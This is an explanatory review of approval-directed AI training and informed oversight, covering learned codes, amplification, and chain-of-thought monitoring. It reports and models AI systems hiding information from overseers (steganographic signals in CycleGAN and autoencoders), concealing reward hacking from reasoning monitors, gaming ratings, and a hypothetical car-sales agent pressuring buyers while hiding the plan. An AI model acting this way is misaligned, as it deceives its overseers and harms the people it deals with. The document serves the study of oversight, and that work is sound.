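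He expects the same difficulty outside memory. Before building a factory, engineers analyse, modify and test preliminary designs. Like a stored code, an early design shows its value much later, so a method that can't handle memory will probably struggle with design work as well. Representations have the advantage that researchers can study them now.

The Arbital protocol avoids the problem for now by not learning its state. Christiano warns there that gradient descent can't optimise an internal representation of state without compromising its format. Presumably he means that once training can alter the record, an entry may keep its form but change its meaning. His proposer and challenger instead receive a complete description of the situation. The proposer can forget part of the history or write down something that may be useful later, and Hugh can rate either like any other action. This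 keeps the state readable, but a long-lived agent would soon have too much history to fit in a description anyone could read.

### Handcrafted features, pre-training and recurrent networks

Engineers used to choose representations by hand. For the car program, an engineer might decide to describe each buyer by the number of messages, the highest offer and the days since the last reply, so a person would have approved every entry in the representation. *Learning representations* treats approval-directed training as a generalisation of this practice. Handcrafted features were already unfashionable when Christiano wrote it, but he could imagine productive collaborations between human engineers and automated searches. He thought it unclear whether good performance required end-to-end training.

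Unsupervised learning, which trains on data without labels, is another partial precedent. For example, a network might learn to fill in missing parts of pictures before it sees any captions. The designer of such an exercise has an idea of what a good representation should capture, and the training score is an easily computed proxy for the designer's judgment. Christiano thinks such a score can approximate the overseer's approval better than the final task does, at least early in training. Handcrafting and unsupervised learning both rely on a person understanding something about the representation, and both use a simple proxy to avoid the effort of collecting ratings.

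Developers usually follow this pre-training with end-to-end fine-tuning on the real task. Christiano asks whether better pre-training could make the fine-tuning almost unnecessary. He notes that most people would want this for a different reason: they have too few labels for fine-tuning. Since others would work on the problem anyway, he didn't recommend it to researchers mainly interested in controlling AI systems.

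Recurrent networks are much harder. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers forward:

next state = g(present state, new input)

where g is the function that the network learns. The state can describe what has happened so far, but it can also contain part of the policy. In the car program, one combination of numbers might mean that the buyer has made two offers, and another might mean "refuse once more, then accept". To approve the second, Hugh would have to judge a half-finished strategy written in a private notation that makes sense only together with g. Christiano considers end-to-end training especially important for such networks. He suggests reproducing their results without it as a challenge problem, but says that it looks very hard and isn't near the top of his own list.

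### Rating what comes back out of the code

Christiano later proposed a way for Hugh to train a code without reading it. One network, the encoder E, turns an image x into a code z = E(x). Another, the decoder D, turns the code back into an image, x′ = D(z). Hugh compares the two images and judges whether x′ is a good reconstruction of x. His judgements define a loss L(x, x′), which is low when he is satisfied, and training adjusts both networks to

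minimise L(x, D(E(x))), with a limit on the size of z

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to reproduce an input through a small code. Here the code's size limit forces the encoder to leave out some information, and Hugh's loss determines which information that is.

For example, suppose the car program encodes each photograph of a car as four binary digits. Each digit records a different detail, is independent of the others, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the code leaves out a detail, the decoder has to guess it and is wrong half the time.

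| Detail | Digit | Hugh's loss if it is wrong | Average loss if the code omits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 0 winter, 1 summer | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Colour of the car | 0 blue, 1 red | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Dent in the door | 0 no, 1 yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Tree beside the car | 0 no, 1 yes | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Exact pattern of the snow | none | 0 | 0 |

The encoder turns a winter photograph of a dented red car beside a tree into 0111. The decoder draws a similar scene with the snow in different places, which Hugh doesn't mind. If the limit drops to three digits, the encoder does best by leaving out the tree, at an average loss of 0.1. A loss that compared the images pixel by pixel might prioritize the snow, because it covers much of the picture. End-to-end training on the sale price would keep whatever helps raise the price. It might drop the dent if the program's advertisements never mention dents, and it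 might record how expensive the houses in the background look.

Hugh's loss therefore has to penalize leaving out details that he expects someone to need later, much as he forecasts the usefulness of an action under MONA. If he doesn't foresee that a buyer will ask about the tree because it drips sap on the paint, the information about the tree is gone.

The agent also has to work with its codes. Christiano's example is changing the season of an image from winter to summer. Let F be a version of this change that the overseer can carry out on ordinary images, and let f be the corresponding operation on codes, which the agent has to learn. Hugh can't write down the right output code, but he can produce it indirectly:

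demonstration: f(z) should equal E(F(D(z)))

For z = 0111, D(z) is the winter picture. Hugh repaints it without the snow and with leaves on the tree, and the new picture is F(D(z)). The encoder turns the new picture into 1111. The training program now has an example of the correct answer, 0111 → 1111, and Hugh has not looked at either code.

He can also rate the agent's own attempts. The decoder shows him the picture before and after the operation, and he gives a rating between 0 and 1:

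rating: L_F(D(z), D(f(z)))

Christiano writes L for this function too, but here a high value is good. The subscript F marks it as a judgement of how well the second picture carries out the requested change.

| f(0111) | What Hugh sees beside the winter picture | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | The same car and tree in summer | 1.0 |
| 1101 | The same scene in summer, but without the dent | 0.2 |
| 0111 | The same winter picture | 0 |

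The training program can use this rating as the score in a policy-gradient update, which makes 1111 more likely. Each operation receives its own rating, and the ratings of later operations don't affect its score.

Training f together with E and D can also make the codes easier to work with. Suppose another encoder numbers the sixteen possible scenes in a random order. It reconstructs pictures just as well, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favour either code. But f would have to memorise a separate answer for each of the eight winter scenes, whereas with the original code f only has to set the first digit to 1. Joint training would therefore favour the original code.

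Training the representation on approval is necessary only because agents have memory and work on long tasks. Christiano says that a designer willing to train the whole system end-to-end can just rate its natural inputs and outputs. But an agent may use an observation months after making it, with a very long chain of operations in between, and training the whole chain on its result isn't practical. A decoder lets the overseer judge one operation at a time. If a code becomes so dense that its decoded form is too long to read, Christiano would build a hierarchy of ever denser codes, with a stronger overseer to unpack each one.

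The scheme addresses Hugh's inability to read the code but does little to reduce the work of rating. He has to judge reconstructions as well as operations, and would almost certainly need a program to predict most of his judgements. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the proposal is realistic. He took it only as a sign that approval-directed agents can, in principle, work with codes their overseers don't understand.

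### What the decoder leaves out

In Christiano's account, the overseer loses nothing by working through the decoder, and can give feedback as well as if they understood the codes directly. That follows only if the decoder shows everything in the code that matters. Suppose the code has a fifth digit, which records whether the house behind the car looks expensive, and the decoder ignores it. Then D(01110) and D(01111) are the same picture. More generally, if two operations f and g satisfy

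D(f(z)) = D(g(z)) for every code z

Hugh must give them the same ratings, however different their output codes are. His approval doesn't influence the fifth digit, but another part of the program that reads the code directly could use that digit to set the price.

Christiano doesn't discuss this case. His size limit offers some protection, because a tight code has no room for a digit that the decoder ignores and that therefore doesn't reduce the reconstruction loss. The protection weakens if the code has spare capacity. It weakens further if anything other than Hugh's judgement is used to train the encoder. For example, training on a sale price that depends on the fifth digit would reward the encoder for keeping that digit.

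Limiting how many numbers a neural network's internal code contains also may not limit its information much, because even one real number can carry a lot. In a toy experiment for a research agenda tentatively named Distilled Representations, Cunningham trained an autoencoder to store a string of 2N binary digits in only N numbers. The loss penalized both reconstruction errors and departures from a preferred code, in which each number equals one of the first N digits. The encoder kept its numbers close to the preferred values and stored the other N digits in small variations around them.

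Hiding a digit in the encoding lowers the loss, as the case N = 1 shows. The encoder could store the string 1, 1 as 1.01 and the string 1, 0 as 0.99. A person who saw 0.99 would take it for a slightly inaccurate 1. The penalty for departing from the preferred value would be 0.01², or 0.0001. Without information about the second digit, the decoder's best output for it would be 0.5, which would add 0.125 to the average squared error over the two digits. Hiding the digit avoids nearly all of that error.

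Cunningham removed most of the hidden information by first training eight autoencoders separately. All eight used the preferred code for the first half of the string, but each hid the second half in a different way. Cunningham then froze the eight decoders and trained a new encoder with them, using one decoder picked at random for each batch. The new encoder soon learned to communicate the first half but mostly failed to communicate the second, because no single way of hiding it worked with every decoder. The method still worked when the preferred code was available for fewer than one example in fifty.

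The strings were random, and several other configurations failed, such as those where the encoders were too weak. Cunningham also expects trouble if some way of hiding information is so natural that separate networks converge on it. For Hugh, a code that several independently trained decoders can read is probably safer than one suited to a single decoder. But he would lose whatever the decoders don't have in common, and some of that may be useful to the agent.

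A decoder can also show things that aren't in the code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to recover the activations from the description. The descriptions usually got the general theme right but often contained false details, such as a king whom the original text never mentioned. If Hugh's decoder behaved like this, he might approve an operation because of a dent that appeared only in the decoder's output.

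### When the parts train together

CycleGAN, an image-translation method, trains two networks together on a loss of this kind. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and the other turned those maps back into photographs. Training required the maps to look like real maps and the final photographs to match the originals. The final photographs came to match almost perfectly, and one even reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey.

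The first network had encoded the dots in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, but the loss required every detail of the original to be recovered, so the map had to carry the extra information. When Chu and colleagues added random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, the reconstructed photograph changed almost as much as with any stronger noise. Ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the signal. They also found that the second network became more sensitive to such signals as training went on, so both networks were in effect being trained to use them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the result and stresses that the first network could satisfy the loss without learning the intended translation, in which a cluster of pixels represents a building.

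Christiano's demonstration formula, E(F(D(z))), contains a similar loop. The decoder draws a picture, Hugh changes it, and the encoder reads the result. If Hugh repaints only the snow and the leaves, a faint signal in the car door will survive his changes. A decoder and encoder that train together could use that signal to carry the fifth digit from one code to the next, while every picture looks normal to him. This is likely only if the loss rewards it, and Hugh's reconstruction loss rewards it less than CycleGAN's does, because he doesn't require every detail to be recovered. But if the encoder and decoder are also trained on the sale price, the incentive could return.

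Training f and D jointly can also lead Hugh to approve a code that doesn't match the image he sees. The reconstruction loss tests the decoder only on codes that the encoder produces from real images. If the entries in a code can be any real numbers, f may produce codes that the encoder never does. Suppose f turns 0111 into a code whose first entry is 1.5, a value the encoder never uses, and also sets the dent entry to 0. Hugh's rating is then the only feedback on how the decoder draws this code. If most of the cars in training have dents, the decoder can get high ratings by drawing a dent for every code that starts with 1.5. Hugh sees a dented car in summer and approves. But the code no longer contains the dent, so a later step that reads the code directly will advertise an undented car.

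This failure is hypothetical, and Christiano suggested joint training for convenience without examining it. A designer could avoid the failure by freezing the decoder before training f, though f might then learn a less convenient code. A designer could also check f's output by re-encoding the decoder's picture and comparing the two codes. In the example, the new code would have a 1 for the dent where f's code had a 0. But training against this check could lead the network to hide signals in the picture, as CycleGAN did, so it is safer to use the check only for testing.

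Adding noise between the components would disrupt a faint signal like CycleGAN's. Noise is a weaker defence if it is present during training, because the networks can then learn a more robust way of hiding information. Replacing one of the networks doesn't work for long either. *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, an earlier essay by Cunningham, considers joining two separately trained networks and continuing to train them end-to-end. At first neither network could decode the other's hidden information, but Cunningham expects them to develop a shared protocol eventually.

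Another approach is to give the extra information its own place. For future work, Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to their three-channel maps so that the network need not hide anything in the visible image. Cunningham also planned to try something similar in future work, with "free bits" that would collect the most important hidden information for researchers to study. Hugh still couldn't read such a channel, but he would know where to look and could measure how much blanking it out changes the agent's actions.

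### Small errors over many operations

No reconstruction is perfect, and repetition makes the errors worse. Image editors that work on compressed codes show this clearly, because an editor may encode and decode the same picture for every change. *REED-VAE* (2025) writes the cycle as

xⁱ⁺¹ = D(E(xⁱ))

where xⁱ is the image after i rounds. Images deteriorate visibly under this formula even if nobody edits them. The remedy in the paper is to train the autoencoder on k rounds in a row and compute the loss on the last image instead of the first reconstruction.

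*Déjà-VAE* (2026) measures the deterioration on 179 images. Between the 5th and the 25th round, the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, lost 12.48 decibels of accuracy, so its squared error grew roughly eighteenfold. A newer method that needs no extra training lost only 0.57 decibels. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the autoencoder from *REED-VAE* was more accurate than the newer method after 5 rounds but much less accurate after 25, at 20.9 decibels against 28.3. An overseer who tests a code over only a few rounds may therefore choose one that does badly over many.

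Christiano's agent would avoid part of this problem because, once it has learned f, it can pass codes from one operation to the next without turning them into pictures. But the operation itself can also cause drift. *Déjà-VAE* compared passing codes directly with converting them to pixels and back. With its improved autoencoder, the two routes worked almost equally well, but the images still drifted because of the editor.

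The demonstrations could teach f to lose information. Suppose that decoding, repainting and encoding a picture makes every dent 1% fainter, so that a dent entry of 1 comes back as 0.99. An operation that imitates E(F(D(z))) will learn to shrink the entry as well as change the season. If all the agent's operations have the same flaw, the entry falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, after a hundred of them, even though the agent has decoded nothing. Hugh is unlikely to notice this when he rates the steps, because he compares each picture with the one just before it and can't see a 1% change in a dent.

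Hugh could detect the fading dent by keeping some of the original photographs and occasionally comparing one with the decoder's output after a hundred operations. If he also trained on that comparison, each operation would be rewarded for a result up to a hundred steps later, as under M-step myopia with a long horizon. The networks would again have to recover an original after many steps that nobody inspects. A similar requirement led CycleGAN to learn to hide the dots on the roof.

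## Strengthening the overseer as representations grow more complex

The car program's code can gradually lose the information about a dent without Hugh noticing, even though he rates every operation. An agent often knows things about its own output that its overseer doesn't, and training on ratings can teach it to exploit the overseer's ignorance. Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the task of preventing this. He proposes letting the overseer call on many copies of the current agent while rating the next one, so that the overseer improves whenever the agent does. His plan for codes too dense for anyone to read depends on this working.

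### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

Agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. Overseer B gives the pair a rating B(x, y), and training makes A better at earning high ratings. B really wants a high value of U(x, y), which may depend on facts that B can't see. The rating that A should expect for an output is

E[B(x, y)] = E[U(x, y)] + E[B(x, y) − U(x, y)]

where E is the average given everything A knows. The last term is the error A expects B to make. If A has no idea which outputs B will overrate, this term is the same for all of them, and A can do no better than maximise U. Arbital's *Informed oversight* expresses the condition by requiring B's rating to be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to A. It adds that this is hard to achieve even if B is smarter than A.

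Christiano's original example is an AI system that should paint original pictures, with an overseer who can't recognise plagiarism. With some invented numbers:

| Picture | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copy of an obscure masterpiece | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Training favours the copied picture by 0.9 to 0.6. The agent knows that it copied the picture, but the overseer, though he may be a far better critic, would have to compare the picture with everything the agent has ever seen to detect the copying. MONA doesn't help, because all the copying happens within one step.

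Hugh could refuse to approve anything he doesn't understand. In an online discussion, Christiano replied that any action has many consequences Hugh understands and many he doesn't, so he can't divide actions into those he understands and those he doesn't. Refusing would also make the agent less useful. Suppose the car program has learned from thousands of sales that messages sent on Sunday evenings get better offers, but nobody knows why. If Hugh approves only what he can explain, the program has no incentive to use what it has learned. If he goes by past results instead, he may be rewarding something he would dislike, such as catching buyers when they are tired. Christiano concedes that relying on past results brings the risk back, even if the overseer judges the present action before seeing its results.

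*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem with a model that predicts what security cameras will show. A planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somehow, but the person watching the predicted footage sees only happy people.

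A small experiment could show whether agents learn to use such gaps. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders suggests training an agent to censor data so that it stays close to the original but doesn't reveal one sensitive variable. The overseer sees each censored batch with the variable's true values for half of the examples, and tries to predict the values for the other half. The agent is rewarded when the overseer fails and when its own decoding network can still recover the variable, so it has a reason to hide the information instead of removing it. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that it could read and the overseer couldn't, but gave no results. The ordinary agent in MONA's loan task later did something similar when it passed on nationality through the tone of its summaries.

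Saunders' set-up also contains a possible remedy. If the agent hands over its decoding network, the overseer can run it to find out how much the censored data reveals. Saunders would let the agent choose how much random noise to add to the copy it hands over, which makes its honesty measurable. For more general tasks, Christiano wants to train agents to explain their actions in as much detail as the overseer asks for. The program that writes the explanations might share weights with the agent so that it can use what the agent has learned. An overseer could then penalise explanations found to be wrong. But an explanation that passes the overseer's checks may not be the real one, and checking it can take more time and skill than Hugh has.

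### Each agent helps to train the next

Christiano (2017), in slides for a talk on his ALBA proposal, gives the procedure in three steps. An expert first trains a weak agent, using demonstrations or feedback. The expert and the agent then work together, and think for longer, to find better decisions than either could alone. The last step is to repeat this, with the pair in the role of the expert. The slides call the program's main function "hopefully_aligned_agent". *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the approach, writes the loop as

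Aₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(H, Aₙ))

Amplify(H, Aₙ) is the human H assisted by many copies of the current agent, Aₙ. Distil uses this slow, expensive team to train a single faster agent.

Suppose that A₀ can answer simple questions about documents, and that Hugh wants to train A₁ to plan negotiations. A₁ proposes a plan for selling a car to one buyer. Hugh has one copy of A₀ check each claim in the plan against the car's service history and another search the buyer's messages for signs of a misunderstanding. He has fifty more each imagine a way the plan could go wrong. He reads their answers, asks further questions and rates the plan. Once A₁ plans well, Hugh can use copies of it, instead of A₀, to rate A₂.

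Hugh rates A₁ with the help of many copies of A₀, which is supposed to keep him better informed than A₁. A₁ should be somewhat more capable than one copy of A₀, but less capable than Hugh working with many copies. Christiano compares the task to building an aligned system with an IQ of 200 when an aligned one with an IQ of 199 is already available. The comparison assumes that capability grows smoothly, which he thinks is almost certain under gradient descent, and that the 199 system is aligned.

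An overseer like this is expensive. If a rating takes as much computing as k actions of the agent, and Hugh's team rates a fraction f of the actions, the average cost of an action is

1 + f × k

With k at 1,000, rating every action would multiply the resources needed by about a thousand, while rating one in 10,000 would add only 10%. But the agent would then have to learn from very few ratings and many unrated actions, which is what semi-supervised reinforcement learning tries to do. Christiano hoped it would be nearly as efficient as ordinary reinforcement learning, and the resources the whole scheme needs depend heavily on whether it is.

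### Imitating the overseer or seeking his approval

A₁ could also learn by copying what Hugh and his assistants would do. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compares this with training on their ratings. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to the model M:

imitation: train M(x) to match the answer that Amp(M) gives to x

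approval: train M(x) to maximise the rating that Amp(M) gives it

With unlimited data, model size and training time, imitation leads to what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who answer questions by asking one another smaller questions. Some of them may make mistakes or behave badly, but all the thinking in the tree is human, so the designers can hope to make it safe by choosing and instructing the people carefully. Approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model optimizes for the approval of the person and the older models below it. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee anything about such a tree, because any of the models may have learned to game its ratings.

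Approval can reward ideas that Hugh's team would never have had. If the team would advise holding out for £950, an imitator learns to advise £950. An agent trained on approval might notice that the buyer needs a car before Monday, suggest £980 with free delivery on Sunday, and get a higher rating. A tree of people may also be unable to reproduce flashes of insight, in which case imitation would fail on any task that needs them. Ratings may also make training more efficient, although Hubinger points out that an imitator could learn almost as much if a powerful language model measured the distance between two answers.

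But the agent also gets a higher rating for a bad idea that sounds convincing. The developers will notice if the idea fails as soon as someone tries it, but if it takes years to fail, approval will look better than imitation until then. The incentive to fool Hugh could also make the agent hide facts from him or make its internal workings harder to inspect. On the other hand, an agent that has learned to provide helpful information makes a better assistant, and so a better overseer for its successor. Hubinger doesn't settle which effect is larger.

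The agent has no incentive to persuade the human if its rating measures how far its answer is from what the human would have said before seeing it. Hubinger notes that this version leads back to HCH, so it also gives up the chance of ideas that no human would have had. Imitation also creates a bad incentive if the agent looks beyond the present step. The agent might give Hugh simpler and less useful answers, because that makes him easier to predict and therefore to imitate. Both methods need myopic training.

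In Christiano's scheme, distillation combines imitation with reinforcement learning on the overseer's ratings. Imitation gets the new agent started, but most of the safety is supposed to come from the ratings and from separate training against rare but disastrous failures. Christiano accepts that using ratings exposes the scheme to the informed oversight problem, but he keeps them because he doubts that imitation alone could compete with systems that other developers train by reinforcement learning.

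### Messages and the codes that compress them

ALBA also requires that the overseer can judge each action without knowing the rest of the agent's policy. The overseer could not judge the remarks in the loan task's summaries this way, because their effect depended on how the agent would read them in its next step. Stored codes are even harder to judge this way, because a list of numbers has no meaning until a later step uses it. Christiano avoided this difficulty in earlier descriptions of the scheme by assuming that the agent works in separate episodes and that people can understand everything it stores between them.

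His hierarchy of codes is an attempt to drop these assumptions. It starts from a set S of simple snippets, such as pieces of English that a person can read and understand in five seconds. A message consists of a snippet, called the head, and a list of further messages that the head refers to, called its arguments. For example, the head might be "X will pay £950 if Y". X is the snippet "the buyer from Leeds", and Y is another message, "a mechanic approves Z", where Z is "the gearbox". The size of a message is

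size = 1 + the sizes of all its arguments

so this one has size 1 + 1 + (1 + 1) = 4. M(S) is the set of all messages of size 1,000 or less. It can express far more than S, although each piece is still something Hugh can read.

The first agent, A, works with snippets. Hugh and many copies of A can together work with whole messages, since each copy needs to handle only a few parts. This team, which Christiano writes as Hᴬ, trains an encoder to compress each message into a single symbol of a new code, S⁺, and a decoder to turn the symbol back into a message. The method is the same as the previous section's method for pictures, with Hᴬ in Hugh's place. A stronger agent, A⁺, then learns to work directly with S⁺ symbols, and Hᴬ uses the decoder to rate A⁺'s operations.

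The same steps produce the next level. Hugh and many copies of A⁺ can work with messages of up to 1,000 S⁺ symbols. They train a second encoder to compress each of these messages into one symbol of S⁺⁺, and then they oversee A⁺⁺, which uses that code. Each level allows a thousand times more text behind a single symbol:

| Code | One symbol unpacks into at most | Reading time at 5 seconds a snippet |
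|---|---|---|
| S | 1 snippet | 5 seconds |
| S⁺ | 1,000 snippets | 83 minutes |
| S⁺⁺ | 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million snippets | 58 days without a break |
| S⁺⁺⁺ | 1 billion snippets | 158 years |

Hugh never has to read the million snippets, because his assistants can read S⁺. Suppose one S⁺⁺ symbol stands for everything the car program remembers about a dealer, and Hugh wants to know whether the dealer ever made a threat. The decoder unpacks the symbol one level, into 1,000 S⁺ symbols, and 1,000 copies of A⁺ each examine one and answer in plain words. If only one copy reports a threat, Hugh can have that symbol unpacked into its 1,000 snippets to get the exact wording, and the team will have examined 2,000 items in total. A question about how the whole history fits together would take more calls, but the copies could still exchange S⁺ symbols instead of English.

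The scheme saves so much reading because Hugh trusts A⁺. If A⁺ has learned to overlook polite threats, all thousand copies will probably overlook them, and Hugh will have no reason to unpack anything. He could unpack a few symbols at random as a check, but he would usually miss a rare omission. So the hierarchy still needs informed oversight to succeed at every level, and a fault in A⁺ affects both the training of A⁺⁺ and the choice of what S⁺⁺ can express.

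The encoders also have to discard information. If a snippet holds 100 bits, a message of 1,000 snippets can hold 100,000 bits. A 10,000-bit symbol can therefore distinguish only a tiny fraction of the possible messages. This may do little harm, since nearly all of those messages are nonsense, but higher levels can't recover details that a lower level has dropped. At the first level, Hugh and copies of A decide what is worth keeping. Two levels up, agents that already think in a compressed code make most of these decisions.

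### Whether the recursion can work

In a 2018 criticism of amplification, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that a team of well-meaning assistants is itself well-meaning. In the version Christiano had described to him, each assistant works for at most a day and none sees the whole task. Yudkowsky asks how assistants who can just about learn algebra in a day could together invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspects they could do it only by carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understands. Their good intentions would then not influence the program's purpose, just as a clerk who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters does not determine what the resulting sentences mean.

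Christiano replied that he doesn't assume a system built from good parts will be good. He thinks a system becomes misaligned when something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. He agrees that aligned assistants could run a harmful optimiser, and that the scheme would then have the same problem it started with. The disagreement is over whether people can split hard thinking into pieces small enough to check, and he hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

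Yudkowsky finds exact imitation the most interesting part of the scheme. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, which isn't true of an agent trained to win that person's approval. But he thinks that a machine able to copy a person so exactly would already have to be dangerously intelligent, and that the guarantee might disappear quickly once the copy is inexact. He gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory emit phone signals. A test can easily confirm that the program solves the cube but may never reveal the signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic and said he was relying on informed oversight to catch the hidden signals. If someone convinced him that informed oversight was impossible, he would largely give up hope for the approach.

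Yudkowsky's objection to inspecting thoughts one at a time applies most directly to approving intermediate steps. He argues that much of what makes people intelligent happens without words, and that someone who can discuss Go but can't get better by playing it lacks something essential. An overseer would therefore have to judge a step like "acquire an intuition for Go", and Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who knew how to judge such steps could build a safe system directly. Christiano says that the overseer would mainly judge the agent's actions and its behaviour in hypothetical situations, and would look inside only to help with that, perhaps through shared weights. This makes the overseer's task easier to imagine, but if the agent's intuition is wrong in a way that no test situation reveals, the overseer would have to rely entirely on the shared weights to detect the error.

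Christiano and Yudkowsky both cite DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in support of their views. The program improved by searching ahead from each position, training its network to predict the result of the search, and searching again with the better network. Christiano sees this as proof that amplification and distillation can reach a very high level. Yudkowsky answers that the rules of Go decide who won, so an outside standard corrects the program at every round, while Hugh's team has only its own opinion of whether it is improving. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he expects that people who thought for long enough would reach good enough answers.

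More generally, Yudkowsky distrusts plans that reach a difficult goal by recursion, since people didn't build aeroplanes by joining birds into larger and larger platforms. Christiano agreed that any safe way of amplifying an agent would also yield a safe AI system without the recursion, though that system would need a great deal of computation, which the recursion is meant to reduce. He saw this implication as a good reason to expect amplification to be hard.

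Steven Byrnes, who defends approval direction in the essay for sceptics mentioned earlier, expects recursive schemes of this kind to fail or to fall short of high capability. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* raises the narrower worry that ALBA can match rival systems that work purely by learning, such as those that recognise objects, but may not match those that depend on search or logic. Christiano thinks a designer could add search fairly easily. He also thinks learning alone may be enough for a complete AI system, though he doesn't consider this especially likely.

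Another critic found a gap in the argument that safety carries over from one agent to the next. Hugh's team might be good at detecting bad agents on average but fail to detect the one it is training now. If the team missed a fault 10% of the time at random, three independent tests would all miss it only once in a thousand times. But if the team has a blind spot for this particular agent, repeating the test won't reveal the fault. Christiano's answer is to make tests of the current agent about half of the assistants' own training. A blind spot would then count as poor average performance, and training should correct it. But correcting it seems to require someone to notice the poor performance, and the team that marks the tests consists of the same assistants.

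Experiments have settled little of this. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent on step ratings from an overseer assisted by copies of that agent. The rater in MONA's coding task worked alone, and the repeated votes in OpenClaw-RL reduce random errors but don't divide the question into parts. An experiment needing fairly few resources would repeat the coding task with a team of copies rating each set of tests, and compare how often the team and a single rater approve a bad set.

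## What approval does to written reasoning and stored notes

Hugh can read a language model's written reasoning himself, whereas he needs a decoder or a team of assistants to judge a compressed code. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and an agent on a long task may keep notes to reread later. Hugh can rate this text, or he can leave it unrated and check it for signs of trouble, which works best when nothing rewards the model for tailoring the text to him.

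Lightman and colleagues, whose step labels appeared earlier, favoured rating reasoning steps. In a 2023 argument quoted in the online discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, they said this should make reasoning easier to interpret, because it encourages a process that people endorse. They also thought it safer, because it rewards good reasoning directly instead of relying on good outcomes as a proxy. Their paper came from OpenAI, but in September 2026 OpenAI listed a nearly opposite practice, which hides the reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. Approval-directed training would have the overseer rate the reasoning that OpenAI hides from these graders.

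### What earns the high rating

Suppose the car program writes out its reasoning about a buyer and then negotiates. It can get more money by pressing a buyer who badly needs a car, and it can mention this plan in its reasoning or leave it out. Hugh gives 0.2 to reasoning that mentions the plan and 0.8 to reasoning that looks harmless. The sale price arrives weeks later and counts as 1.0 if the program pressed the buyer and 0.7 if it didn't.

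| What the program does | Hugh's rating | Price | Price alone | Price and rating | MONA, reasoning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the plan and presses the buyer | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Presses the buyer without mentioning it | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Doesn't press the buyer | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

If the program is rewarded only for the price, it learns to press the buyer but gains nothing by hiding this, so Hugh may find out by reading its reasoning. If the reasoning is rewarded for both the price and the rating, the program scores highest by pressing the buyer without saying so. Under MONA, stating a plan to press the buyer scores worst, and concealing the plan scores no better than not having one. Because those last two options tie, the program keeps whichever habit it started with, as in the trivial tests.

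Hugh could instead rate candour, giving 0.8 when the reasoning accurately describes what the program goes on to do and 0.2 otherwise. Adding the price brings the three totals to 1.8, 1.2 and 1.5, so the program learns to pressure the buyer and to say so in its reasoning. This makes the reasoning clearer than before but leaves the buyer no better off.

### Penalising reasoning that looks bad

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in 2025 with agents that write code. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a monitor with access to the agents' reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only their actions and outputs. But training against such a monitor could also encourage the agents to conceal the hacking, which would make their reasoning less useful for detecting it.

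Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on difficult problems with a deliberately faulty checker, which accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning for signs of hacking, and the training reward combined its score with the checker's. The trained model learned to write reasoning that satisfied the monitor but still gave hacked answers.

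Their remedy was to add a reward for reasoning that gives away the answer. For each problem, the model writes 16 attempts, and the program computes

information reward = log P(answer | its own reasoning) − log (average P(answer | reasoning) over the 16 attempts)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning but only 0.3 on average over the group, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reasoning is so bland that the answer would be equally likely after any of the 16, the reward is zero. (The actual program also divides by the length of the answer and caps the result.) With this term added, the model hacked less and its reasoning became more transparent, even though the monitor's score still counted.

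The formula needs no overseer or labels, but it measures what the model can get out of the reasoning, which may be more than Hugh can. A model could also maximise it by copying the answer into the reasoning, although Anwar and colleagues did not see this happen. They prove that if the reasoning carries I nats of information about whether an answer is a hack, beyond what the question already reveals, reading it improves even a perfect monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I). With I at 0.02, that is 20 percentage points. A real monitor gains less if it misunderstands the reasoning or misjudges what counts as a hack.

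### Rewarding disclosure

Anwar and colleagues also tried rating candour directly. A monitor read only the question and the reasoning, then judged whether the answer was a hack. The model earned +1 if the monitor was right and −1 if it was wrong, so an openly planned hack earned as much as honest work. They treat this method as an optimistic reference point because the scoring requires someone who already knows which answers are hacks.

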